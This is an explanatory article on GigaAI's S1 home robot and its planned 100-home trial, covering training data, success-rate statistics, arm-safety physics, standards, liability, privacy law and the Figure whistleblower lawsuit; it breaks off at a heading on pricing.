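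The breakfast that 武 ordered on 5 June came out well, but one success is compatible with almost any success rate. Even a robot that failed 19 times out of 20 would have a 5% chance of getting it right for a visiting reporter. By the same 5% standard, GigaAI would need 29 successful breakfasts in a row to support a claim of a 90% success rate, and 299 in a row to support a claim of 99%.

GigaAI could test how well the S1 works in kitchens it has never seen by having it try to make one breakfast in each of the 100 homes in the household trial, before any training there, and publishing how many it finished. The 100 attempts would give the success rate to within about ten percentage points.

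## Can testing in homes close the gaps?

The household trial would show how well the S1 works. GigaAI also wants to put the unfinished robot in people's homes because it needs recordings of housework for training, and there are far too few of them.

### The missing data

Robotics has no equivalent to the internet text that language models learned from, as Li pointed out. Chen Yihao, a Tsinghua University researcher who runs a robot training centre in Zhejiang province, told 房 and colleagues that recordings of touch and force during real housework are especially rare, and that sending robots from place to place to collect them is extremely expensive. At the traditional pace, he said, gathering enough data to train a general household robot could take a century or more.

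The article doesn't give the amount of data or the pace of collection behind this estimate. 雷峰网's *对话小米具身游洋威* (2026), an interview with You Yangwei, who leads work on robot manipulation at the electronics company Xiaomi, puts the data robots still need for a breakthrough like the one GPT-3.5 brought to chatbots at about ten million hours. Collecting that much in a century means 100,000 hours a year, about what 50 robots would record if each worked 2,000 hours a year. A century is therefore plausible for one organisation with a few dozen robots, but ten times as many robots would cut it to a decade.

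Chen Yihao's centre plans to collect its data without robots. People do housework wearing light, flexible sensors that record their movements and what they touch. Software then converts the recordings into examples for robots. The centre aims to collect 600,000 hours in 2026 and 1.5 million in 2027. At the 2027 rate, collecting ten million hours would take less than seven years.

The conversion is a weak point because the recordings come from human hands and the S1 has clamp-like grippers. Ye and colleagues, who built GigaAI's model GigaBrain-0.7, had to do a lot of work even on recordings from a simpler device, a handheld gripper. They threw out clips in which the tracking jittered or froze, and recalculated each movement for the robot's arm. They then checked in simulation that the arm could make the movement and replayed a sample on a real robot.

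Simulation is cheaper still, but 人民日报海外版 notes that it is a poor substitute for physical feedback, especially with soft objects and complicated contact. Goldberg gives the example of pushing a pencil across a table with one finger. The pencil soon swivels away, and nobody can predict exactly how, because its motion depends on microscopic contacts underneath it. People manage by putting their fingers around the pencil to keep hold of it whichever way it turns. A robot also needs ways to compensate for unpredictable errors, and only handling real objects can show whether they work.

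GigaAI's own data has changed in the same direction. *GigaBrain-0* (2025) used artificial recordings, generated by a world model, because real ones took so much time and money. In February 2026, such recordings still made up about 6,000 of the 10,000 hours behind *GigaBrain-0.5M*. By August they were only 11% of the data for GigaBrain-0.7, and real robots supplied 55%. (Some of the real recordings came from other groups' datasets.)

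### How GigaAI trains its models

Ye Yun, the GigaAI vice-president, told 房 and colleagues that the company's method has three layers: simulating the world, matching the simulation to actions, and improving through experience. GigaAI's papers supply the details. The training goes roughly like this:

1. **Video.** The starting point is an existing model that has learned from web videos how scenes change. In *GigaWorld-Policy* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GigaAI then trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings and first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks.
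2. **World model.** The network learns to predict what the cameras will see next if the robot makes a particular movement.
3. **Matching to actions.** Recordings from the robot that will do the work pair pictures and instructions with exact movements. From these, the network learns to choose a batch of movements and to predict the pictures that would follow. It can't use the future pictures to choose the movements, since a working robot won't have them.
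4. **Real attempts.** The robot tries the chore while a person stands by to correct it. GigaAI then retrains both the world model and the network that controls the robot on the recordings, and the robot tries again.

The *GigaWorld-Policy* papers cover the first three steps and *GigaBrain-0.5M* describes the fourth, but they use different networks. It is unclear how much of this the S1 uses.

Predicting pictures in the third step helps the network learn more from each recording. A movement is only a short list of numbers, and a network can often reproduce it without learning why it worked. A picture of the result contains far more information, such as whether the cup moved with the gripper or stayed behind. After training, the robot can save time by computing only the movements, without predicting pictures.

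In the fourth step, GigaAI scores attempts as π∗0.6 does, at a cost of one point per moment. The world model estimates a value, *v*, which is roughly minus the number of moments the robot still needs. If distant rewards count as much as near ones, the score for a stretch of *n* moments is

*A* = −*n* + *v*(after) − *v*(before)

Suppose the robot seems to be 100 moments from finishing. If it seems to be 80 moments away ten moments later, *A* = −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, and the stretch was better than expected. If it instead seems to be 95 away, *A* = −10 − 95 + 100 = −5, and the stretch was worse than expected. A failed attempt can therefore contain good stretches. In one of GigaAI's laundry tests, the estimate worsened when a green garment got in the way of the fold and recovered when the robot moved it aside.

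*GigaBrain-0.5M* reports nearly perfect success rates after this training on laundry, box packing and espresso. GigaAI compared its method with the π∗0.6 method by applying both to its own network. That is a fair comparison of the methods, but it doesn't show that GigaAI's robots are better than Physical Intelligence's.

Outside tests show weaker results. RoboChallenge is a benchmark that runs companies' models on its own robots. An intermediate GigaAI model led the benchmark's table in February 2026 with an average success rate of 51.67% over 30 tasks, compared with 42.67% for π0.5. GigaAI's model had first trained on demonstrations of each task, so even this result is weak evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar kitchens.

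*GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the S1's breakfast task. Using the paper's model, a robot arm heated food successfully in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 or 6 for each of four other models. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and chance could easily explain the lead. The test also used a standard research arm without wheels, so it didn't include the moving around that the S1 has to do.

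### The same results from a tenth of the data?

Ye Yun told 房 and colleagues that GigaAI's model can match the results of full training with about a tenth of the experimental data. This claim covers only the third step, matching predictions to actions, and doesn't count the thousands of hours of video used in the first two steps.

If true, this would matter a great deal for homes. The fruit-picking task in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* came with about 3.9 hours of demonstrations. A robot that needed as much for each of seven chores would take 27 hours to teach in every new home, which no family would put up with. A tenth of that is under three hours, or one afternoon with a technician. (Most chores are harder than picking fruit, so both totals are probably too low.)

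房 and colleagues don't say which tasks the claim refers to or how many attempts GigaAI made. If the demonstrations are all much alike, any decent model might get the same result with a tenth of them, because the rest add nothing. To rule this out, GigaAI would have to train another model on the same tenth and show that it does worse.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* provides some indirect support. A version already trained to predict the consequences of actions learned to pick fruit in fewer training steps than one without that training, and ended up more successful. Both versions had the same demonstrations, though, so the saving was in computing time.

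### What 100 homes would add

GigaAI hasn't announced how long the household trial will last or how much the robots will work. If 100 robots each worked four hours a day for 90 days, they would log

100 × 4 × 90 = 36,000 hours

This is only 6% of what Chen Yihao's centre plans to collect from people in 2026. It is also small compared with the more than 100,000 hours of real manipulation that Xiaomi used to train its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model, according to 雷峰网. But it is a lot for GigaAI. The Maker H01, which looks very similar to the S1, supplied 44% of the real-robot video frames for GigaBrain-0.7, or roughly 9,000 hours.

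| Data | Hours | The trial's 36,000 hours in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Maker H01 recordings for GigaBrain-0.7 | About 9,000 | 4 times as much |
| All real-robot recordings for GigaBrain-0.7 | 20,536 | 1.8 times as much |
| All movement data for GigaBrain-0.7 | 37,257 | 97% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | More than 100,000 | Less than 36% |
| Wearable sensors, planned for 2026 | 600,000 | 6% |
| Estimated shortfall | About 10 million | 0.4% |

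Four hours a day is optimistic. The battery would allow it, but few families have that many hours of chores that an S1 can do. At one hour a day, the total falls to 9,000 hours. GigaAI would also discard part of the recordings, since Ye and colleagues remove long stretches in which the robot stands still.

The trial would add long chores, which are scarce in the existing data. The 20,536 hours from real robots consist of 1.8 million recordings averaging about 41 seconds each. The S1's breakfast task took nearly eight minutes. Given that average, fewer than one recording in eleven can be that long.

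Testing in homes would also add recordings of failures. At five chores a day, 100 robots would make 45,000 attempts in 90 days, and at the success rate from Figure's 30 homes, nearly 20,000 of them would fail. An hour of failed attempts can be more useful for training than an hour of correct demonstrations. A person steering a robot rarely lets the gripper slip halfway off a fridge handle, so the demonstrations contain few examples of what to do next. A robot working alone gets into that position because of the way it normally moves, so it will probably get into it again. *GigaBrain-0.5M* makes a similar point, that a robot's own attempts resemble what it will do in use more closely than demonstrations do. If a person then takes over and closes the gripper properly, the recording shows both the mistake and how to correct it.

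Failed attempts can also help train a world model, which predicts how an attempt would turn out without using a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes a world model for testing robot software, trained partly on recorded attempts labeled by whether they succeeded. A world model that had seen only good demonstrations would presumably predict success far too often. *GigaWorld-0* (2025) set out a more ambitious goal, in which robots' attempts keep improving the world model, which in turn generates better training data.

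Nobody knows how many hours of demonstrations an hour of recorded failure can replace, and the number would fall quickly as failures repeat. The first ten slips on a fridge handle are useful, but most of the next five hundred would add little. Somebody also has to label each attempt and, for the most valuable recordings, take over from the robot at the right moment. GigaAI's experiments had experts standing by for this. In 100 homes, remote staff or the family would have to do it, and the recordings would be usable only if the family had agreed to let them leave the flat.

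### Homes first, or hotels?

Zhu told 武 that AI should move beyond screens and solve people's problems in the real world. GigaAI's publicity in 今日热点网 says that SeeLight deliberately chose the home, one of the hardest places for a robot. Neither statement explains why such a hard place should come first.

Xu Huazhe, an assistant professor at Tsinghua who founded a robot company, gave 房 and colleagues a better argument. He said factory work is too repetitive to prepare a robot for the complexity of the real world, whereas homes are messy and varied enough to produce general intelligence. π0.5 succeeded in new homes after training on data from many others, which supports part of his argument.

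But a company can get varied data without asking families to live with an unfinished robot. It can rent flats, or pay people to record themselves doing housework, which is how Figure got most of its improvement in unfamiliar homes. Only residents can provide data on their own habits, such as whose cup is whose and where the medicine goes. Testing in occupied homes is therefore most justified for the first gap in the Global Times headline, understanding varied needs.

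But robots can work on speed and reliability almost anywhere. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes GigaAI's latest model, which trains on the same movements at several speeds so that a robot can change pace as it works. This training doesn't require a family. Huang Qingqiu, Morphi's chief technology officer, calls the home the end point rather than the starting point, 人民日报海外版 reports. Huang would first build up robots' abilities in hotels and apartments, where tasks are frequent and complex and the company can get the data back. Zeno Robotics (芝诺机器人), whose wheeled robots make beds in pairs, plans to begin with hotels, laundries and care facilities, where co-founder Wu Yuhan says the tasks are more clearly defined.

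Robots would get more practice in hotels than in homes. A robot that looks after 15 hotel rooms would make 1,350 beds in 90 days, while a robot with one bed to make a day would make 90. Hotels also have staff who can step in. Repetition can make robots more reliable. In four months at Xiaomi's own factory, its robots' success rate at fitting self-tapping nuts rose from 90.2% to 98%, so they made about a fifth as many mistakes. You expects factories to adopt such robots before homes do.

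However, hotel beds are nearly identical, so practice on 1,350 of them would help a robot make that kind of bed reliably but do little to prepare it for a child's bunk with a cat on it. Hotel work can raise the success rate for each step, but the robot would still need to be trained and tested in other homes.

The two camps differ less in practice than their statements suggest. Huang's starting places include apartments, and GigaAI started in an apartment complex. The company now also describes Red Star Macalline's furniture malls as a "transit station" on the way to the home and expects experience there to improve its world model. The robots' cameras would capture plenty of sofas and kitchens in the malls' furnished rooms. But these showrooms are as tidy as the model flat, and a robot that greets visitors and patrols the aisles gets no practice at handling objects.

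### One chore at a time?

Cao Qixin, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who has worked on robots for nearly 30 years, objects to building an all-purpose robot. In *人形机器人走进家庭做家务，还有多远？* (上观新闻, 2026), Cao says that anyone who wants to do everything will never get into the home. Companies spend heavily on data to teach robots to make beds and fold towels, yet success rates are low and people still have to intervene, so Cao asks whether people are serving the robots. Cao thinks engineers should take on one narrow job at a time, such as sweeping, then cleaning windows, then cooking rice, and put robots in nursing homes before family homes.

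Past experience supports Cao's view. Shi Xiang, an engineer at Dreame, an appliance maker whose products include robot vacuums, said at the same event that the robot vacuum is almost the only product of this kind to have reached homes. A robot with a narrow job is also much easier to test for reliability, because there are fewer situations to cover.

The approach works less well for chores that need arms. Fan Yidi, who works on robot hands in Shanghai, wants a robot to move clothes from the washing machine to the dryer and then shake the lint out of the filter. Fan says robots can do the separate movements but struggle to do the whole sequence. A machine for that job would need most of the S1's hardware, and buying another pair of arms for the dishwasher would be wasteful. Specializing in one chore does not necessarily make the software better either, since Physical Intelligence's general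 model π0.7 matched specially trained models on their own chores. A sensible compromise would be an all-purpose robot that at first offers only the two or three chores it does reliably.

Wu Yiming raised a more fundamental objection, telling 房 and colleagues that intelligence means understanding the world rather than memorising it, and that companies relying on ever more data have yet to produce a striking breakthrough. If data alone can never produce that understanding, collecting more data in homes or hotels will not be enough.

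If Wu Yiming is right, success in unfamiliar homes should level off well short of what a product needs, even as companies add data. So far it hasn't clearly done so. Recordings of people greatly improved Figure's results in new homes, and Ye and colleagues found that difficult tasks became more reliable as they added data. But Figure's 56% is still far from 99%, and success could easily level off in between. Neither more data nor a better theory of space will let a robot predict exactly where Goldberg's pencil goes, so any successful robot will need to watch what happens and correct itself.

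### What a trial would have to record

The household trial could settle some of these arguments, but GigaAI would have to keep the uncut log and publish results from it, because a good training dataset isn't necessarily good evidence. GigaAI cuts long pauses before training, but those pauses are part of why robots are slow. *GigaBrain-0.5M* also describes software that smooths over the moments when a person takes control, and a buyer would want to count those interventions.

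The log should contain every attempt, including those that the robot or the family abandoned. Each entry should record the chore, the home, the time taken, the software version and whether the whole chore met a standard fixed in advance. It should also list interventions by residents, remote staff and visiting engineers separately, with the minutes each intervention took, so that a chore completed with a remote operator's help isn't mistaken for the robot's own work.

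Families will soon stop asking for chores that the robot does badly, so its success rate can rise even if the robot has not improved. GigaAI could avoid this by having every S1 repeat the same few chores in the first, fourth and twelfth weeks, whatever else the family uses it for.

Even a real improvement may come from the robot getting used to one kitchen or getting better at kitchens in general. To find out which, GigaAI could train on recordings from 80 of the homes and leave out the other 20. If the new software also did better in those 20, the trial would have improved the robot for people who weren't in it. That result matters most for a product, and publishing only the average for all 100 homes would hide it.

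The choice of homes matters more than the number of attempts. Attempts in one home resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an attempt somewhere else. If *k* homes each supply *m* attempts, and *ρ* measures how similar attempts in the same home are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), they are worth about as much as

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent attempts. Take *ρ* = 0.2 as an illustration. Ninety breakfasts in each of 100 homes make 9,000 attempts, which are worth about 480 independent ones and would give the success rate to within about 4 or 5 percentage points. The same 9,000 breakfasts in ten homes are worth only about 50, and the margin grows to 14 points.

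The formula also works only if the homes are a fair sample of the ones GigaAI wants to sell to. GigaAI plans to choose families of different kinds, which is better than taking whoever lives nearest. Choosing at random within each kind would be better still, because it would stop anyone from picking the flats that are easiest for the robot, such as those with the widest corridors. The company should also report how many families dropped out, since they are likely to be the ones with the worst results.

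The community test can't meet this standard, however long it runs. Testing in a hundred flats in Guanggu Zhiyu would give a precise success rate only for that community, where every flat may have the same fridge handle. The test's log would still be worth publishing, because it could show how often people had to step in and whether the S1 got faster between June and December.

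## What must be safe and private before a robot works in a home?

GigaAI wants its household trial to include homes with elderly people, children and pets. The S1 will move its arms close to them and film them while it works. Ye told 房 and colleagues that a robot needs long testing in real settings before it can be safely handed to ordinary families, and that a company should approach the job with a sense of awe.

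Liu Shaoshan, the head of the Shenzhen robotics centre, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that home robots face four hurdles: intelligence, reliable safety, cost and social trust. A robot that finishes 99% of its chores has done well on intelligence, but the other 1% could include an accident that no family would accept.

A trial is a weak way to find rare accidents. Suppose 100 robots attempt 45,000 chores in 90 days and hurt nobody. At the usual 95% confidence, this shows only that the injury rate is below about one in 15,000 chores. At five chores a day, there could still be about one injury a year for every eight homes. Engineers therefore have to build most of the safety into the robot before it arrives.

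### How a robot can hurt someone

| Hazard | Example | Does a wheeled base help? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | An arm swings into a child standing behind the robot | Not with the arms |
| Crushing | The gripper traps someone's fingers against a cupboard | No |
| Tipping over | The robot falls on a person or a pet | Yes, a lot |
| Dropped or hot objects | Hot soup spills on a toddler | A little, because the robot is steadier |
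| Wrong action | The robot hands over the wrong tablets | No |

Sun Tao, a professor at Tianjin University, warned 房 and colleagues that a robot of 40 to 45 kilograms could endanger a family by toppling, even if its perception and decisions were safe. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance and may collapse if the power fails, while one on a broad wheeled base normally stays upright with its motors off.

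It can still tip if someone pushes it hard enough. A push *F* at height *h* overcomes the robot's weight when

*Fh* > *Mgb*

where *M* is the robot's mass, *g* is the strength of gravity and *b* is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the edge of its base. For an illustrative robot of 80 kilograms with a base 50 centimetres wide, a steady push of about 130 newtons at a height of 1.5 metres is enough. If the base were a quarter narrower, as the S2's may be, about 100 newtons would do it. The S2's longer reach would make matters worse whenever it leaned out with a load. The changes that help the S2 fit into small flats could therefore make it easier to knock over, unless GigaAI also puts more weight low down.

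A wheeled robot can run over a foot or a pet's tail, or roll off the top of a staircase. The S1 is also nearly silent on a flat floor, so a person with poor hearing may not notice it coming.

A robot that brought the wrong tablets could do more harm than any of these, and no force sensor would detect the mistake. The couple aged 75 who wrote to GigaAI asked for reminders, which are safer than deliveries because the person still picks up the packet and can read it. 人民日报海外版 reports that the industry expects robots to enter ordinary homes within three to five years and at first to offer elderly people only non-medical help, which would leave the tablets to people.

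### Why a small error can become a hard push

Sun told 房 and colleagues that most humanoid robots' arms use stiff position control. The software gives the arm a target position, and the motors force it towards that position even if something is in the way. In a cluttered, unevenly lit home, camera measurements can be off by centimetres, so the arm may hit something other than its target with what Sun described as tens of kilograms of force.

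Under this kind of control, the arm behaves like a spring stretched between where it is and where the software wants it to be. The force is

*F* = *kx*

where *x* is the distance still to go and *k* is the stiffness, in newtons per metre. Suppose the robot reaches for a cup, but a child's hand is in the way and stops the gripper 2 centimetres short of its target. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the arm presses on the hand with 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 newtons. With a stiffness of 500, it presses with 10 newtons.

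The first is about the weight of 20 kilograms, which agrees with Sun's description, and the second is the weight of a litre of water. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, allows 140 newtons of steady force on a hand and 65 on the face. Those limits are for adult workers, so a child would need lower ones.

The obvious remedy is a softer arm, with either springy joints or software that lets the motors give way when pushed. But a softer arm is less precise under load. A one-kilogram pan pulls down with about 10 newtons, which makes the soft arm sag by 2 centimetres and the stiff one by only a millimetre. The software can compensate by aiming higher if the weight is known, but a jug gets lighter as the robot pours. A home robot's arm should therefore be soft near people and stiffen only when a task requires it.

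*F* = *kx* describes the steady push after contact. The first blow depends more on how heavy the arm is and how fast it is moving. At the moment of greatest force, all the energy of the movement has gone into squeezing whatever lies between the arm and the body:

½*mv*² = ½*cx*², so *F* = *v*√(*cm*)

Here *m* is the moving mass, *v* is its speed and *c* is the stiffness of the contact, including any padding. If an arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms hits something at half a metre per second and the contact stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, the force peaks at 100 newtons. Halving the speed halves the peak, but the movement takes twice as long. Padding that makes the contact a quarter as stiff also halves the peak without slowing the arm, though it adds bulk and would get in the way on a gripper.

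A lighter arm also hits with less force. Sun's team is trying to replace the heavy motors at the joints with a lighter drive that imitates muscles and tendons. The team hopes this will make the robot lighter and let it carry more, which would avoid the usual trade-off between safety and strength.

Chen Yihao, who runs the training centre in Zhejiang, is working on sensors instead. He told 房 and colleagues that a large humanoid's limbs sweep through a wide area, and that a robot following preset paths can't detect a person or pet approaching from behind or the side. His centre is developing two kinds of protection:

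- **Pressure-sensing skin** covers the body and stops the robot as soon as something touches it.
- **Ultrasonic sensors** work like a car's parking sensors. They detect people and objects nearby so that the robot can slow down before it touches them.

The skin can act only after contact. If the arm is moving at half a metre per second and the robot takes a twentieth of a second to react, the arm travels another 2.5 centimetres. A stiff arm could exert up to 250 newtons over that distance, so the skin works best on an arm that is already soft. The ultrasonic sensors avoid this delay, but in a small kitchen somebody is nearly always close, so the robot would spend most of its time moving slowly.

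Stopping isn't always safe. A robot that freezes with someone's fingers trapped keeps squeezing them, and one that halts while carrying a bowl of soup may spill it. It must be able to detect when to back away or put something down instead. It also has to touch people for tasks such as handing over a glass, so it can't treat every contact as an emergency. Chen Yihao's team is working on a touch-sensitive gripper that can distinguish hot from cold and smooth from rough, and adjust its grip. That should help with dropped and hot objects, but not with choosing the right tablets.

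### A safety engineer sues Figure

The best-known dispute about home robot safety involves Figure, which tested its robots in 30 rented homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he accuses Figure of dismissing safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

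The complaint describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, left a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep in its stainless-steel door and narrowly missed an employee. In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore also reports impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. Gruendel says the impacts measured twenty times the threshold of pain and estimates that the robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

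Gruendel also alleges that Figure's chief engineer removed one safety feature because he disliked how it looked. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blogger's account of the complaint, adds that the robots had no reliable way to sense people nearby and had not completed the safety certification needed to work on their own. It also says Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop.

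Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since then.

Even a verdict might not settle whether the robots were dangerous. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the law firm DDG, explains that Gruendel is suing under California rules that protect employees who report safety problems. Figure fired him on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings. Under one of these rules, if an employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. The court must therefore mainly decide why Figure fired Gruendel. It could find for him because he reasonably believed the robots were unsafe, or for Figure because his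 work was poor, without deciding how hard a Figure 02 can hit.

The case also involves a different robot from the S1, and Figure has since introduced Figure 03, which has softer outer materials. But the case shows which measurements a buyer should ask for. The reports on the S1 don't give impact forces or stopping distances, or describe an emergency stop.

### Which rules would apply to the S1?

Safety standards would normally require such measurements. The most relevant one is ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, from the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition dates from 2014 and covers "mobile servant robots", which travel around and handle objects for people. The S1 fits that description. China adopted this edition in 2018 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 36530, so companies generally don't have to follow it.

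ISO put a draft of the revision to a vote between August and November 2024 and registered the final text on 24 July 2025, but the text was still in the approval phase in June 2026. The new edition covers service robots in both personal and commercial use, and sets requirements based on the conditions in which a robot and a person touch. It also has more on functional safety, which concerns whether protective functions keep working when something else fails. This matters for a robot that runs on a neural network, because nobody can check every movement the network might produce. A separate, much simpler controller can limit the arm's speed and force regardless of the network's output, and engineers can test that controller thoroughly.

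A newer ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), would not apply to the S1. It covers robots that balance and could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, two stages behind the revision of ISO 13482.

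This leaves a gap for two-legged robots in homes. The engineering association IEEE (2025) points out in a report on humanoids that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stand steadily by themselves. The S1's wheels are an advantage here too, because the existing standard suits it better than it suits Figure's robots.

ISO is also preparing a more general document, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, on rules common to industrial and service robots. It recognises that people of any age or ability may use a service robot. It was only a working draft, so it is unlikely to affect the S1 soon.

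Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a platform that will track each humanoid from development and sale to repair and recycling. A standards committee under China's industry ministry led the work. An accompanying specification requires every humanoid to have a 29-character identity code: two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and seventeen for the individual robot.

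GigaAI calls the S1 a humanoid, so it would presumably need a code. After an accident, investigators could use the code to find the maker, the model and the repair history. They couldn't identify from the code alone which version of the software was moving the arm, which could matter more if GigaAI updates the robot every few weeks. The robot would still need a force limit, because the code wouldn't prevent it from hitting too hard.

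### Who pays for the damage?

If a robot on sale in China injures someone because of a defect, the victim can normally claim from the manufacturer or the seller without proving that either was careless. In *智能眼镜偷拍空姐引关注* (朱, 2026), an article about smart glasses, the lawyer Wu Di explained that China's Product Quality Law recognises defects in design, manufacture and warnings. Wu doubted that a written notice in the manual would always be an adequate warning. For a home robot, an arm that is too stiff could be a design defect, a loose gripper a manufacturing defect, and a missing warning about carrying hot soup near children a warning defect.

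A bad decision by a neural network is harder to classify. If every S1 with the same software would have picked the wrong packet, the design looks defective. If the robot learned the mistake in one family's kitchen, GigaAI might argue that the defect didn't exist when it delivered the robot, which is a defence under Chinese law. This could easily happen, because Ye told China Daily that the S1 keeps learning through daily use. The argument would be weaker if an update from the company caused the mistake. The law also requires manufacturers to deal with defects they discover after delivery, for example by issuing a warning or a recall.

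Liability is less clear in the household trial because the robots are free. The Product Quality Law covers products made for sale, and a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product into circulation. A court might decide that lending a hundred robots to the public counts as circulation, but a family could not count on that. If the law didn't apply, an injured person would probably have to show that GigaAI was at fault.

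The trial agreement therefore matters, but GigaAI had not released its full details as of early June. The agreement can't remove all of the company's liability, because China's Civil Code voids any clause that excludes liability for injuring the other party. But it could leave the family to pay for a scratched floor or a broken vase. Visitors sign nothing, so the agreement should state who compensates them. The family might share the blame if it ignored a warning, for example by letting a child ride on the base. GigaAI would have to pay for insurance and repairs, and these costs will affect the price of any later product.

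### What does the company record?

Fang and colleagues compare taking in a home robot to installing a data-collecting terminal that is online 24 hours a day, and ask where the limits are. Ye gave China Daily part of an answer, saying that GigaAI will, with users' informed consent, collect data that the robot generates while it performs tasks. Ye said the company will use this data only for product research and optimisation, which includes checking the robot's functions, finding faults and improving it.

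Ye's statement rules out selling the recordings to advertisers, but "product research" is broad enough to include training every later robot. It is unclear when a task begins and ends, because the S1 scans the whole home before its first chore, and a robot waiting for a command may need to keep its microphone on all day. The statement also gives no time limit for keeping recordings.

Liu Shaoshan proposed three rules to 人民日报海外版:

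1. Process images and make decisions on the robot as far as possible, and send less sensitive information to the cloud.
2. Collect only the data that the task requires.
3. Protect the data with hardware isolation, encryption, access controls and security audits, so that privacy is part of the robot from the start.

The second rule would let the S1 look at a table while clearing it, but not keep a recording of the family eating. The third would limit which employees can open a recording and require a log of each time they do.

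China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, already limits the collection of personal information to what is necessary. Consent must be informed and voluntary, and people can withdraw it. A company needs separate consent for sensitive information, such as health data or faces used for identification. A recording that shows a medicine packet on the kitchen table contains health data.

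The law exempts people who handle information for their own family affairs, such as a resident filming a birthday party, but it covers a company that receives the film. One resident therefore can't consent for everybody the robot sees. A grandmother who lives in the flat and a neighbour who drops in each need to give their own consent. A parent or guardian has to consent for any child under 14, whose information is always sensitive. This includes visiting schoolfriends, whose parents may not know about the robot.

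A visitor mode, in which the robot either stops working or works without saving any pictures, would be more practical than asking every visitor to sign a consent form. GigaAI could also remove faces from recordings before they leave the flat, but a name on an envelope or a distinctive living room might still identify the family.

A robot needs to tell family members apart to know whose cup is whose, and the simplest way is by face. That would also bring it under China's rules on face recognition, which require separate consent and in principle forbid sending the data over the internet, according to RFID世界网's *苹果摄像头* (2026), an unsigned trade article. The article also cites a China Youth Daily survey in which 63.1% of respondents worried that smart devices would leak their private information.

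### On the robot or in the cloud?

Chen Yingying, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher, told 房 and colleagues that a robot that could understand and decide without an internet connection would keep the family's data at home. This is technically realistic, as Sacra's *Figure AI*, an investor profile, reports that Figure's Helix model runs entirely on two chips inside the robot, one for planning and one for movement. Local processing is also physically safer, because a lost connection can't interrupt a robot holding a hot pan. But the robot has to carry and power its own computer, which limits the size of its neural network.

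Liu's first rule would protect a family only if GigaAI also limited what the robot uploads, because a robot can make every decision locally and still send its recordings later. Sacra reports that Helix learns from the logs of working robots, and GigaAI wants recordings from homes for the same purpose.

Some new cameras protect privacy by not keeping pictures. RFID世界网 describes a rumoured Apple home camera that would send its owner a short text, such as a note that the dog is in the living room. A camera from China Telecom's AI institute reduces each picture to abstract features and immediately destroys the original. It can still raise an alarm within five seconds if an elderly person falls in the bathroom.

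A robot could similarly use text to get help with planning, for example by sending the cloud a list of the objects on the table and receiving the order in which to clear them. However, the list might still mention medicine, and text is nearly useless for teaching a gripper how to hold a glass, which requires pictures and recorded movements. A fair compromise would be to keep recordings on the robot by default and let the family choose which ones to send. Most families would probably agree to share a clip of a failed attempt to open the fridge, once they had checked that it showed nothing private.

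### Who else can look through the cameras?

Remote help is harder to reconcile with privacy because an operator has to see the room live. Weave's robots already rely on remote staff for some folding. If the S1 gets stuck with a family's laundry, a stranger may look into the bedroom to help it. Ye's statement to China Daily covers data collection but not live viewing, and GigaAI hasn't said whether it would use remote operators in the household trial.

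If it does, the robot should ask before each session, and the resident should be able to end it at any time. It should also refuse to let operators into rooms that the family has closed to them. An operator who only needs to untangle a sleeve could work from a picture in which software has blurred everything except the laundry. (Blurring has a safety cost, because the operator also has to see a child who runs up to the robot.)

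People in the room need to know when someone is watching, and smart glasses show how easily a warning light can fail. 孙 and 杨 (2026), in *智能眼镜成“偷拍神器”*, found stickers on sale for 2 to 10 yuan that cover the recording light without setting off the glasses' tamper alarm. One shop had sold more than 7,000. Some glasses had no outward light at all, and most made a sound only the wearer could hear. A visitor may not know what a light on a robot means, so a spoken announcement would be clearer. When nobody should be watching, a shutter over the lenses protects people better than a promise not to watch, although the robot couldn't work with it closed.

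Criminals might also want access. Since May 2026, China's internet regulator and three other departments have been cracking down on the trade in footage from hacked and hidden cameras. 孙 and 杨 report that the campaign has removed more than 22,000 illegal posts and called in 14 makers of video-surveillance apps. A hacked S1 could be more dangerous than a hacked security camera because an intruder could drive it from room to room and use its arms. GigaAI should therefore ensure that no remote command, even from its own staff, can override the robot's force limits or stop button.

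## What would make a home robot worth paying for?

A robot that is safe and protects a family's privacy may still cost more than its work is worth. GigaAI's household trial can't show whether the work is worth the price, because the families won't pay anything. The closest thing to a commercial test in China is the cleaning service that X Square Robot has run with the home-services platform 58.com since March 2026. Customers in Shenzhen and Beijing pay 149 yuan, about 22 dollars, for a three-hour visit.

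### A cleaner, a robot and an engineer

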